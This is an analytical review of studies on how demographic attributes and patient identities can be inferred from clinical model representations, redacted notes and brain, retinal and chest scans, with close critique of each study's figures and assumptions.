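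Some of the highest scores are the least surprising. Doctors diagnose kidney disease largely from blood tests such as creatinine, so a model that reads blood tests ought to detect it. The SOFA score includes creatinine and bilirubin, so a model that predicts it has to track kidney and liver function closely. Illnesses that the model does not need to detect for its task are a more informative test. Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, found that a single linear layer could detect 25 disorders, including chronic ones with almost no link to death, from the hidden layers of mortality models with an average AUC of about 0.7.

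Liao and Voldman offer a second line of evidence, which is weaker than the probes. They gave all 18 static attributes to a SOFA model for sepsis patients at different stages of the network. The typical error was 1.69 or 1.70 points with the attributes and 1.69 without them. They then added a penalty that shrinks weights that do not help the prediction, and the weights that handled the static attributes shrank by factors of between a hundred and ten million. They take both results as support for the view that the time series already contained the static information.

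The same results would appear if the attributes were irrelevant to the prediction. A patient's SOFA score tomorrow depends heavily on how the organs are working today, and once a model has that information, the patient's sex may add nothing, whether or not the measurements reveal it. Adding eye color would presumably leave the error unchanged too, but that would not show that heart rates encode eye color. The claim has to rest on the probes, which show directly that the attributes are recoverable.

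### From an AUC to one patient

A probe with an AUC of 0.81 for race can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags as Black, because relatively few of the patients are Black.

Liao and Voldman's data contained 3,384 stays by Black patients and 26,271 by White patients, so 11.4% of the stays used for the race test were by Black patients. Suppose that the probe's scores follow a bell curve in each group, that the two curves are equally wide, and that their centers are d standard deviations apart. Then:

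AUC = Φ(d/√2)

An AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a d of about 1.24. If the attacker puts the cut-off halfway between the two centers, the probe correctly classifies Φ(d/2), or about 73%, of each group, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 114 are Black and 886 are White. The probe flags 84 of the Black patients and 237 of the White ones, so only 26% of those flagged are Black. That is more than double the 11.4% in the whole group, so the probe has learned something about race. But an attacker who ignored the probe and guessed "White" for everyone would be right 88.6% of the time. Using the probe at the cut-off that makes the fewest errors would raise this only to about 89.3%.

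An attacker can be more accurate by flagging fewer people. If the attacker raises the cut-off until only 1% of White patients exceed it, the probe flags about 16 Black patients and 9 White ones, so 64% of the flags are right, but it misses 98 of the 114 Black patients. Flags are also more accurate for common attributes. Half of the patients are 67 or over, and with an AUC of 0.869, a halfway cut-off would be correct for about 79% of the patients it flags as older.

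These figures assume an idealized pair of curves, and the real scores will differ somewhat. They still suggest that a company could use such a probe to treat a flagged group differently on average, for example by charging higher prices, even though the probe is usually wrong about individuals. Someone who wanted to know one particular patient's race would learn little from it.

Liao and Voldman warn that the leak creates a risk of re-identification, but they did not test this, and their three demographic attributes would help an attacker only slightly. Under the same assumptions, the probe correctly predicts sex for 77% of patients, age group for 79% and race for 73%. If the errors are independent, all three predictions are correct for only about 44% of patients. The three attributes divide people into only eight groups, which would have about 2,500 members each if they were equal in size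 and the ZIP area was close to the Safe Harbor minimum of 20,000 people. An attacker who already had a short list of candidates would gain more, because sex alone might halve it.

### A study that found no leak

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, reached a very different conclusion. They wanted representations that work equally well in different hospitals. In their method, Record2Vec, a language model writes a short clinical summary of 48 hours of a patient's measurements, and a second model converts the summary into an embedding. They tried it on MIMIC-IV and on two datasets from other hospital systems, HiRID and PPICU.

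To check for leaks, they trained probes to predict sex and age from these embeddings and from several other representations. The simplest was a grid with one value per variable per hour and missing values filled in. They report that, with every representation, the trained sex probe predicted the same sex for every patient, and they conclude that all of the representations contain almost no information about sex.

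This would be hard to reconcile with Liao and Voldman's AUC of 0.857 for sex in MIMIC-IV, and the detailed results in Ji and colleagues' own appendix contradict it. The table gives the appendix's AUCs for sex. Each range covers several ways of filling in missing values, wording the instructions or building the probe.

| Representation and probe | HiRID | MIMIC-IV | PPICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, best probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
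| Grid, LSTM probe | 0.53–0.56 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Embedding of the full record as text | 0.62–0.65 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Embedding of a summary by MedGemma, a medical language model | 0.58–0.60 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.57–0.65 |

The grids clearly contained the signal, but the LSTM probes failed to detect it, apparently because of a training problem. On one HiRID grid, the LSTM averaged 0.555 over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.109, which is consistent with three runs stuck at 0.5 and a fourth reaching about 0.72. A stuck probe gives the same answer for everyone, so its score can't show whether the data contain the signal.

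The statement about constant guesses may also come from a mislabeled measure. Ji and colleagues' summary table labels its results for sex as AUCs, and the value 0.639 recurs for PPICU. Since 63.9% of PPICU patients are of the more common sex, a probe that always guesses that sex has an accuracy of 0.639, but its AUC is 0.5. The column therefore probably shows accuracy.

Ji and colleagues' narrower claim, that Record2Vec does not make sex easier to infer than the alternatives, is better supported. The AUCs fall from about 0.8 for the grids to between 0.6 and 0.7 for embeddings of the full text, and a little further for embeddings of summaries. Each step can lose information about the patient but cannot add any. For example, a summary that calls creatinine "elevated" may omit the exact level, which differs between men and women. But an AUC of 0.6 or more is well above chance, so summarizing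 weakened the signal without removing it.

The age probes did badly on every input. On a scale where guessing the average age for every patient gives an error of 1, the probes on the MIMIC-IV grids had an error of about 0.98, and those on the summaries did no better than the guess. Liao and Voldman told older from younger patients in the same database with an AUC of 0.876. A weak probe is again the more likely explanation for the gap. The two teams selected somewhat different variables, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since Ji and colleagues' list includes kidney tests, blood pressure and other measurements that change with age. Ji and colleagues could have caught the problem by checking that each probe could find the attribute in the raw measurements before trusting its failure to find it in an embedding.

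Ji and colleagues' probes also transferred poorly between databases. Most of the sex probes trained on HiRID or MIMIC-IV had AUCs below 0.6 on PPICU, whatever the representation, while Liao and Voldman's had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.73 when trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU. Ji and colleagues' three databases record different sets of variables, which makes any transfer harder. An attacker who knew the sex of some PPICU patients could train a probe on them directly, and would then be closer to the AUC of 0.80 that the best probe reached on that hospital's own grids.

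## Inferring where patients live, and who they are, from redacted notes

Clinical notes often state personal details that a model would otherwise have to infer from heart rates and blood tests. Nurses write "she" and "her husband", and doctors mention jobs and hobbies. Before a hospital shares notes under Safe Harbor, it usually runs them through a program that redacts names, dates, addresses and other listed identifiers. The program may miss some, and even if it catches every one, a model may be able to guess the redacted facts from the rest of the text.

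Early evidence of such inference concerned race, which Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center, all of whom described themselves as Black or White. They deleted words that state race, such as "Caucasian" and "African-American", and trained models on the remaining text. The best model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia.

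Some of the signal came from illnesses that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Some came from descriptions of skin, because nurses used words like "pale" and "reddened" mainly for White patients. References to family life also contributed, as the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women in MIMIC-III and 50% of married Black women. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73. They also showed ten of the redacted notes to each of 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time. A doctor reading through the notes before release would probably not have noticed the leak.

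### Two routes around the redaction

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, asked whether redacted notes also reveal things that Safe Harbor does hide, such as where a patient lives. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second. A patient's identity, which includes facts such as address and occupation, has arrows to three kinds of content:

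- sensitive facts, such as the birth date and ZIP code
- medical facts, such as the diagnosis
- facts that seem harmless, such as a hobby

All three have arrows to the note. Redaction cuts the arrow from the sensitive facts to the note, but two indirect connections remain:

redacted note ← medical facts ← identity → sensitive facts

redacted note ← harmless facts ← identity → sensitive facts

In their example, a note gives a patient's birth date and ZIP code and mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Even if the date and ZIP code are redacted, a reader can still guess that she is an adult woman who lives in a wealthy area.

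The graph shows how information could get around the redaction, but not how much gets through. Neither route would reveal anything about an address if people in every neighborhood had the same illnesses and hobbies. In New York, the differences between neighborhoods are large. Jiang and colleagues mapped their patients by ZIP code and found that the average hospital stay ranged from under four days to almost nine, and the share of patients with government insurance ranged from 6% to 88%.

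### Guessing the borough

To measure the leak, the researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system. They redacted the notes with Philter, a widely used program that combines rules, word lists and statistical methods. They trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict facts about the patients from the redacted text. This version had previously been trained only on general text, not clinical notes. The researchers kept each patient's notes together when dividing the data for training and testing, so the model could not score well by recognizing a patient from the training data.

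One of the facts was the patient's home borough, with a sixth category for people from outside the five boroughs. The table gives results for three versions of the input.

| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 0.5857 |
| Redacted note | 0.7835 |
| Full note | 0.8278 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that the rule treats as safe, and that seemingly harmless content contributes more than medical content. The figures don't establish either claim. A diagnosis alone helps only a little in predicting where a patient lives. But the rest of a redacted note also includes medical details such as drugs, test results and treatments, so the rise from 0.5857 to 0.7835 cannot be attributed to non-medical details such as hobbies.

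The full notes are also a poor benchmark. A model could predict the borough almost every time from a patient's address, but the AUC on the full notes was only 0.8278. Few of these notes, therefore, probably gave an address in the part that the model processed, which for BERT is at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Redaction may have made little difference to the borough predictions mainly because the notes contained little about the borough to redact. It makes a much larger difference to re-identification, because a full note may contain the patient's name.

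The model may also have learned which hospital a note came from. NYU Langone has hospitals in Manhattan, in Brooklyn and on Long Island, and people often go to one near home. A building's abbreviation or a template that only one campus uses would help the model predict the borough without revealing anything about the patient's life. Jiang and colleagues do not report training and evaluating the model on notes from a single campus, which could have tested this. The objection applies less to the result based on diagnosis alone, which does not use the wording of the notes, although different campuses may treat different illnesses.

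### From six predictions to one patient

Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attack that identifies a particular person. They trained a separate model for each of six attributes, chosen as rough substitutes for the sex, birth date and ZIP code in Sweeney's work. They used borough, area income and insurance in place of the ZIP code. They used the year and month of the note in place of the birth date, reasoning that notes often mention the patient's age.

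| Attribute | Categories | May a Safe Harbor release include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | Yes |
| Year of the note | 10 | Yes |
| Month of the note | 12 | No |
| Borough, or outside the city | 6 | Not by name, but a three-digit ZIP code largely reveals it |
| Income of the ZIP area, above or below the median | 2 | Not on the list, but it depends on a full ZIP code, which the hospital must remove |
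| Insurance, public or private | 2 | Yes |

The attacker first uses the models to predict the six attributes from a redacted note. The attacker then searches a list of patients for everyone who matches all six predictions and picks one of them at random.

The six attributes define 2 × 10 × 12 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations. If the 170,283 patients were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30 patients. An attacker who got all six attributes right and then picked one of those patients at random would be correct about 3.4% of the time. To identify the patient for 0.34% of notes, the attacker would need to get all six attributes right for about one note in ten.

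If the model's prediction of the month is uncertain, an attacker can also accept the three most likely months instead of one. This makes the group of matching people about three times as large, so it helps only if it more than triples the chance that the group includes the patient. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of such choices, and the best of them succeeded 0.34% of the time. Always guessing the most common categories succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the models did about 37 times better.

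That baseline of 0.0091% is surprisingly high. An attacker who ignores the note should do no better than someone who picks a name at random from the whole list, because a larger group is more likely to include the patient but also has more names to choose from. With 170,283 names, the chance is about 0.0006%. The baseline may be higher because the list contained only the 17,000 or so patients in the test data, which would raise the chance to about 0.006%. If so, the 0.34% would fall roughly tenfold with the hospital's full list.

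Another possible explanation is that Jiang and colleagues multiplied the accuracies for the six attributes as if they were independent, although income, insurance and borough tend to be correlated. Their plot of the results fits this explanation better, because its axis for the chance of picking the right patient from a group ends at 4%, about what groups of 30 from the full list would produce. If this explanation is right, the models' advantage over blind guessing was much larger than 37-fold, but the success rate was still well under 1%.

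### What the attacker already has

The attack recovers less hidden information than the number of predicted attributes suggests, because a Safe Harbor release may already include the patient's sex, the year of the note and the type of insurance. The models predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, as expected for notes that use "he" and "she" throughout. In New York, three-digit ZIP codes nearly identify the borough, since 104 is the Bronx and 112 is Brooklyn. The only two attributes that Safe Harbor clearly withholds are the month of the note and the income of the ZIP area, and the month was among the hardest to predict.

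To train the models, the attacker also needs redacted notes from patients whose attributes are known, and these would be difficult to get. A thousand notes were enough to beat random guessing on every attribute, though accuracy improved with more. Jiang and colleagues reply that attackers can draw on stolen data and public records such as voter lists. A voter list could supply names but contains no notes to train on, whereas stolen hospital records might include them.

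Second, Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has a complete list of patients, and acknowledge that a partial list would make the attack harder. The list also has to include the month and year of each patient's note and the patient's type of insurance, which no voter register does. A register could supply only sex, borough and, through the address, the income of the area. These three facts divide New York City's 8.8 million residents into 20 groups of about 440,000 people each. Adding an exact age, which notes often mention, would still leave about 5,000 people in an average group.

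The attack is therefore most realistic for someone who already holds administrative records on the same patients, such as an insurer or a thief with a stolen billing file. Such an attacker knows who the patients are but could learn what their doctors wrote about them. The HHS test had a far lower match rate, 0.013%, but it used a commercial database that anyone could buy.

Jiang and colleagues argue that even 0.34% is a lot of people in a large dataset. Among the 50,920 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, it would be about 170. But an attacker who picked one name for each patient would also have more than 50,000 wrong names, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the attacker could tell which were right. An attacker might be able to do so by focusing on confident predictions and small groups.

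They also apply the rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 of them, though the multiplication gives about 945,000. This assumes that hospitals release notes on all of these people and that attackers have a matching patient list for each hospital system, none much longer than NYU's. If an attacker had to search a single national list, each of the 5,760 combinations would match about 48,000 people on average. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people are now at risk.

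### Side information

Jiang and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because a real attacker would not choose at random from the final group. The attacker might know something else about the patient, or use an AI agent to compare the note with web searches and social media. The researchers did not test this, but it is the strongest reason to think 0.34% is too low, because their attack reduces each note to six broad categories and never uses the diagnosis, drugs or hobby to narrow the group.

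A simulation suggests that combinations of facts not on the Safe Harbor list could single out many patients. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors describing a patient to a chatbot one fact at a time. They used 133,262 synthetic records and revealed up to 11 such facts about each of 5,000 patients, including the decade of age, sex, race, two diagnoses and the main drug. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five records, and 64.6% matched only one. It typically took seven facts to get below five matches, or four if the rarest came first.

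The result supports the claim that a note can narrow a list of patients much further than six broad categories can. It doesn't show that an attacker can name the patient, because a list with diagnoses and drugs is harder to obtain than one with sex and address. A patient who is unique among 133,262 synthetic records may also match many people in a country of more than 300 million.

Other details in a note can also identify a patient. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the examples of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken lift, and one who left prison on a particular date. A neighbor could recognize the first patient without a list, and someone with access to prison records might find the second.

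Ford and colleagues point out that an attacker can use such details against only one person at a time. They judge the risk to be very low when redacted notes stay in a secure research environment, such as those in the UK, where organizations control access to the data and its use. That assessment does not cover notes that a hospital sells or hands over, which the recipient can compare with any other data. Jiang and colleagues are mainly concerned with such notes.

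### Identifiers that redaction misses

Redaction programs often miss some of the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list, although the arguments so far assume they remove them all. This is particularly true when a hospital uses a program trained on another hospital's notes. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), one redaction model trained on a standard collection of notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while dictionary-lookup tools found 97%.

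Local shorthand is harder to define than names are. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested redaction on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators first marked 5,322 identifiers by hand as an answer key. Two purpose-built programs, Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII, found 76% and 80% of them. TiDE normally has a list of each patient's real details to search for, but the researchers withheld it to make the comparison equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best overall of eight general language models, found 96%.

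Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed in one run, 61 were specific to the hospital, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH". When Palacios and colleagues named these categories in the instructions, the model caught 48 of the 61. They wrote those instructions after studying the model's mistakes on the same notes, so the improvement might be smaller on other notes.

The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which at first counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers, including codes for operating rooms and the names of campuses. The researchers then went back to the ten notes with the largest disagreements and marked the newly recognized terms wherever they appeared, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, Sonnet's score with the original instructions fell from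 97% to 85%. The drop would be smaller across all 100 notes, since these ten were the worst cases, but it shows that a program can score well partly because the annotators missed the same identifiers it did.

Safe Harbor does not clearly require the removal of building names. Palacios and colleagues count them under the rule's catch-all for unique identifying characteristics, but HHS allows the names of treating doctors to stay, and those can also point to a particular hospital. If Philter left campus names in the NYU notes, Jiang and colleagues' model could use them to predict a patient's borough whether or not the rule requires their removal. Palacios and colleagues did not test Philter, so their study shows only that other tools commonly leave such names in.

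A hospital could redact more aggressively, but it would lose clinical content. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) inserted fake identifiers into 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 Canadian referral letters, then tested several redaction programs on them. One program, a version of the medical language model ClinicalBERT that had been trained partly on MIMIC-III, found 95% of the identifying words in the discharge summaries, and 89% of the words it removed were identifiers. In the referral letters it found 93%, but only 20% of the words it removed were on the researchers' list of identifiers. Some of the rest were probably names of doctors and clinics, which the researchers had chosen to keep, but a program that removes so much can also delete a drug or a test result.

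### Matching notes to patient profiles

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, measured how many patients are exposed by the identifiers that redaction misses, which a count of those identifiers does not show. They attacked redacted notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, another New York hospital system. For each patient, they had a profile with up to 14 fields, including the medical record number, birth date, sex, race, address and date of the note.

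Their method, DIRI (De-Identification/Re-Identification), uses one language model to turn a redacted note into an embedding and another to do the same for a profile. The dot product of the two embeddings is a score for how well the note and profile fit. The researchers trained the models on redacted notes whose profiles they knew, so that true pairs would score highest. They then tested the models on other patients' notes, counting how often the top-scoring profile was the right one.

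DIRI matched about 90% of the unredacted notes to the right patient. Morris and colleagues then redacted the notes with Philter, with a program designed for Dutch medical records, and with a version of ClinicalBERT. ClinicalBERT protected the notes best, but even after it masked more than 20% of the text, DIRI matched 9% of the notes to the right patient among several thousand. A random guess would have been right well under 0.1% of the time.

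The 9% is much higher than Jiang and colleagues' 0.34%, partly because DIRI had fewer patients to choose from and far more detailed profiles. Morris and colleagues also chose notes that were unusually easy to match. When they took the first note on file for each patient, DIRI matched 5%. They raised this to 90% by selecting notes that repeated many of the profile's fields near the beginning and by giving the model more of each note. Typical redacted notes would probably be harder to match than those they tested.

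The researchers attributed about half of DIRI's correct matches on heavily masked notes to quasi-identifiers. In one case, the patient's age, sex and city were enough because nobody else in the database shared all three. Safe Harbor permits the age and sex but generally not the city, so this match depended partly on a detail that redaction should have removed. The 9% therefore combines failed redaction with inference from permitted facts, and the study does not measure how much each contributes.

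Like Jiang and colleagues' attack, DIRI requires a list that few outsiders would have. Morris and colleagues intend it mainly as a test that a hospital can run on its own notes before sharing them, since the hospital already has the profiles. A low match rate would be only weak reassurance, because DIRI sometimes chose the wrong patient with 99% confidence when the note still contained the right medical record number. Someone could have identified those patients by searching for the number.

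## Matching scans of the same person through image embeddings

DIRI could match a redacted note only by comparing it with a profile of facts such as the patient's address and birth date. An attacker who holds two scans can compare the images directly, without a profile. If two hospitals have scanned the same woman's head, both files still show her anatomy after the hospitals delete her name.

### Anatomy as an identifier

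Matching works when a feature differs more between people than it changes within one person. The folds of the brain, the sinuses and the blood vessels of the retina fit this description fairly well. Age, disease and a different scanner change how these features look, but usually by less than they differ between two unrelated people.

Heinrich (2026), in *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, searched a German hospital's archive of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) head scans from 5,770 patients for matches to 112 of them. For each of the 112, Heinrich took single slices from the latest examination, removed any other scans from the same day, and compared the slices with 247,804 slices from the remaining examinations. The software marked distinctive points in each pair of images and counted how many matched. With a slice through the maxillary sinus, a cavity beside the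 nose, the best match belonged to the right patient in 107 of 112 cases (96%). The method still worked on examinations up to 14 years apart. When Heinrich combined slices from four regions, the right patient ranked first in all but two cases, one of which was a child scanned at 10 and again at 17.

Scans of the same person can also be matched from the brain alone. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues, 2026) linked scans after skull-stripping, which removes everything except the brain from the image. The method aligned each scan to a standard template, evened out the brightness, and measured how similar each pair was, for example by correlating the two images point by point. The scores formed two clusters, one for pairs from the same person and one for pairs from different people, so a program could set the threshold between them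 without being told which pairs matched. For 227 people in a long-running Alzheimer's study, two of the four similarity measures classified every pair correctly. Most of the paired scans were taken one to three years apart on different generations of scanner, and some of the people had developed dementia in between.

Neither method uses a trained model, and both do far better than people. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, 33 radiologists looked at chest X-rays at least a day after reading an earlier batch. They said they remembered half of the patients they had seen before, but also a fifth of those they had not seen.

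An encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, can preserve the information needed to match two scans of the same person without learning who that person is. To be useful for detecting dementia, it has to represent the shape of the brain in detail, and that shape also distinguishes one person from another. How easily scans can be matched depends on how much of that distinctive detail the embedding keeps.

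### Five encoders and two sets of brain scans

A hospital might release embeddings instead of scans to avoid sharing the scans themselves. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tested how well this conceals patients' identities. In their scenario, the hospital publishes one embedding per scan, without names or other labels. The attacker never sees the hospital's scans, but knows which public encoder the hospital used and has other scans of some of the same people, perhaps from another clinic. The attacker runs the encoder on these other scans and looks for the result closest to each released embedding, since a correct match links two records of the same person.

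Bajar and colleagues tested five published encoders without further training, none of which had been trained to recognize individuals. Three were trained on brain MRI. DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary images, and SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs in many kinds of medical scans.

The scans came from two public datasets of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease and some without, which none of the encoders had seen before. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scans each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people with 4 to 12 scans each, over as many as nine visits. To compare two embeddings, z and z′, Bajar and colleagues used a score based on the Canberra distance:

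s = 1 / (1 + Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|))

The sum runs over all the numbers in the embedding. It divides each difference by the combined size of the two numbers, so a large number cannot dominate the result. For example, the embeddings (2, 10) and (3, 10) differ by 1/5 in the first position and not at all in the second, which gives a score of 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. Comparing (2, 10) with (6, 5) gives 0.55.

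Each scan served in turn as the query and was compared with all the other scans in the same dataset, which form the gallery. The rank-1 match rate is the share of queries whose most similar scan in the gallery belongs to the same person. The table gives this rate for each encoder and shows how well a probe predicted the patient's sex from the same embeddings.

| Encoder | Match rate, OASIS-2 | Match rate, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
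|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL (brain MRI) | 92.05% | 99.71% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT (ordinary images) | 82.35% | 98.70% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR (brain MRI) | 66.47% | 97.87% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL (brain MRI) | 57.64% | 98.16% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D (many organs) | 13.94% | 89.58% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Random guess | 0.68% | 1.45% | 50% | 50% |

Even the lowest match rate, 13.94%, is about 20 times the rate expected from guessing. The most surprising result is that DINO-ViT, which was not trained on medical images, matched more of the OASIS-2 patients than two encoders specialized for brain scans.

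The training methods did not encourage matching, and some may have made it harder. 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL learned to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one scan and dissimilar embeddings to different scans. This training treats scans from two visits by the same person as different, so it could have made their embeddings less similar. AnatCL learned to give similar embeddings to people of similar age and brain anatomy. Its training uses three anatomical descriptors, and Bajar and colleagues found that these alone matched patients almost as well as the full embedding.

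The paper suggests that SAM-Med3D leaked least because outlining organs is a different kind of task. The model also received scans without any brain-specific preparation, whereas AnatCL received detailed maps of gray matter. The encoders differ in too many ways for the study to show which difference mattered.

An attacker may not need an encoder. Bajar and colleagues also matched patients using 15 brain measurements from FreeSurfer, a standard analysis program, and got 75.00% on OASIS-2 and 99.93% on MIRIAD. A hospital that released a small table of brain measurements instead of embeddings would therefore run a similar risk.

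### Sex from the same embeddings

The probe for sex was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Bajar and colleagues tested it on people whose scans were not used to train it. Its scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the shares of women and men it classified correctly.

The encoders rank differently on matching and on sex inference. AnatCL's embeddings were the easiest to match in both datasets but revealed the least about sex. SAM-Med3D's were the hardest to match but revealed the second most about sex in both. A hospital that chose SAM-Med3D to prevent matching would reveal more about its patients' sex than one that chose AnatCL, so it would have to test for each risk separately.

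Most of the sex probes failed when Bajar and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. Only the SAM-Med3D probes still worked, with balanced accuracies of 81% on MIRIAD and 79% on OASIS-2. The Brain-MRI-SSL probe fell from 95.5% to 50.3% on MIRIAD. An attacker with no labeled scans from the same source would therefore learn much less than the table suggests.

Some of these failures may be easy to repair, however. The 3D-Neuro-SimCLR probe scored exactly 50% on MIRIAD, and its reported precision is what a probe would get by labelling everyone a woman. The Brain-MRI-SSL probe appears from its figures to have done nearly the same. This can happen when a new scanner shifts all the embeddings in one direction, even if men and women remain well separated. An attacker who expected roughly equal numbers of men and women could move the cut-off until the probe labelled about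 half of them women, and would probably recover some of the lost accuracy.

Gichoya and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that X-rays can also reveal race. It is more obvious how brain scans could reveal sex, since men's brains are larger on average, but Bajar and colleagues did not examine which features their probes used.

### The dispute over near-identical images

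The MRI study followed an argument about similar tests on other parts of the body. In July 2025, Nebbia and colleagues published *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* in npj Digital Medicine. They used embeddings from foundation models to match patients in retinal photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), and chest X-rays. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks.

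Engelmann, Wagner, Keane and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2026. In their title, they attribute the reported matches to "near-identical images, not foundation models". According to Bajar and colleagues, Engelmann's group questions whether some of the matches reflect anything specific to foundation models, or only similar images taken in similar conditions.

Near-identical images can make the risk of re-identification look larger than it is. A clinic may photograph an eye twice within a minute. If one photograph is the query and the other is in the gallery, a match shows only that two nearly identical pictures have nearly identical embeddings. An attacker whose images came from a different clinic or year would not find a near-identical image in the gallery.

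The objection is right that foundation models are not to blame if a simpler method can match the same images. This is the case for brain MRI, where Sharma and colleagues matched scans with ordinary correlations. But this part of the objection matters less to patients, who are no safer if the matching can be done with a simpler method.

Later work on the retina does not settle the dispute. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) tested a model trained to recognize people from photographs in the Rotterdam Study, a large population study. The model found the right person among thousands more than 97% of the time. Removing near-duplicates, meaning photographs of the same part of the retina from the same visit and device, made no discernible difference. Retinas can therefore be distinctive across visits. But Rotterdam staff usually took a second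 photograph only when the first was poor, so the dataset had few pairs of good-quality near-duplicates to begin with. The model was also trained specifically for this task, unlike the foundation models.

Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, tested foundation models more directly. They added a small classifier to embeddings of OCT scans from general and specialist models, which they did not retrain. They examined whether people could be re-identified from scans taken on the same device and on different devices. Matching across devices is harder because the two images are less alike. They conclude that foundation models make re-identification possible, which supports Nebbia and colleagues.

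For chest X-rays, a strong result also comes from a model trained specifically to match patients. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, the model ranked an image of the same patient first for 99.6% of queries in a test set of 25,596 images. This shows that chest X-rays can identify people, but not that an encoder trained for another task will preserve the information needed to match them.

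Sources disagree about what a 94% figure from the 2025 research measures. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* reports it as the accuracy of predicting demographic attributes from retinal images. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes a commentary that reports it as a re-identification rate. The commentary also stresses that attribute prediction and re-identification are different risks.

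### Same-visit scans and small galleries

According to *MIRIAD* (Malone, Cash and colleagues, 2013), the paper that introduced the MIRIAD dataset, most people had two scans back to back at the first visit and at weeks 6 and 38, so that researchers could check whether their measurements were repeatable. The same radiographer made every scan on the same machine. Bajar and colleagues say that their scans are not near-duplicates because MIRIAD's follow-ups were between two weeks and two years apart, but some scans were taken at the same visit.

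Malone and colleagues' attendance figures imply that 185 visits produced two scans, and *Fast segmentation with the NextBrain histological atlas* gives the same number of repeats. So 370 of the 708 scans, just over half, came from a visit that produced another scan. Bajar and colleagues excluded only the query scan from the gallery, so the other scan from the same visit was still available as a match.

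Their appendix tests whether MIRIAD was easier because it has more scans per person, but it does not remove the twins. They randomly kept two to five scans per person and repeated this ten times, so some twins would have remained. AnatCL's match rate fell from 99.71% to 98.83%, while SAM-Med3D's fell from 89.58% to 62.46%.

Near-identical images do not account for the main result, though they may have inflated the MIRIAD figures for the weaker encoders. AnatCL failed on only about two of the 708 MIRIAD scans. Even if both were among the 338 scans without a near-identical twin, it would still have matched 99.4% of those. SAM-Med3D failed on about 74 scans, so it matched at least 78% of those without a twin. OASIS-2 is a cleaner test because its scans of each person are at least a year apart, and AnatCL still matched 92.05% of them.

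The size of the gallery is a bigger limitation. In OASIS-2, a patient's own scan has to be more similar to the query than the scans of only 149 other people. Suppose that each additional stranger has the same small chance of beating the true match, whatever the query. With Heinrich's 5,770 people, AnatCL's rate would then be:

0.9205^(5,769/149) ≈ 0.04

That is a match rate of 4%. But if the failures come from a few unusual scans that would be hard to match in any gallery, the rate would stay close to 92%. The study cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

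Sharma and colleagues' perfect scores have the same weakness. Comparing 227 people across two phases of a study produces about 51,000 pairs of different people. If one such pair in 100,000 looked like the same person, the test could easily have included no such pair, but a search through a million scans would produce about ten false matches.

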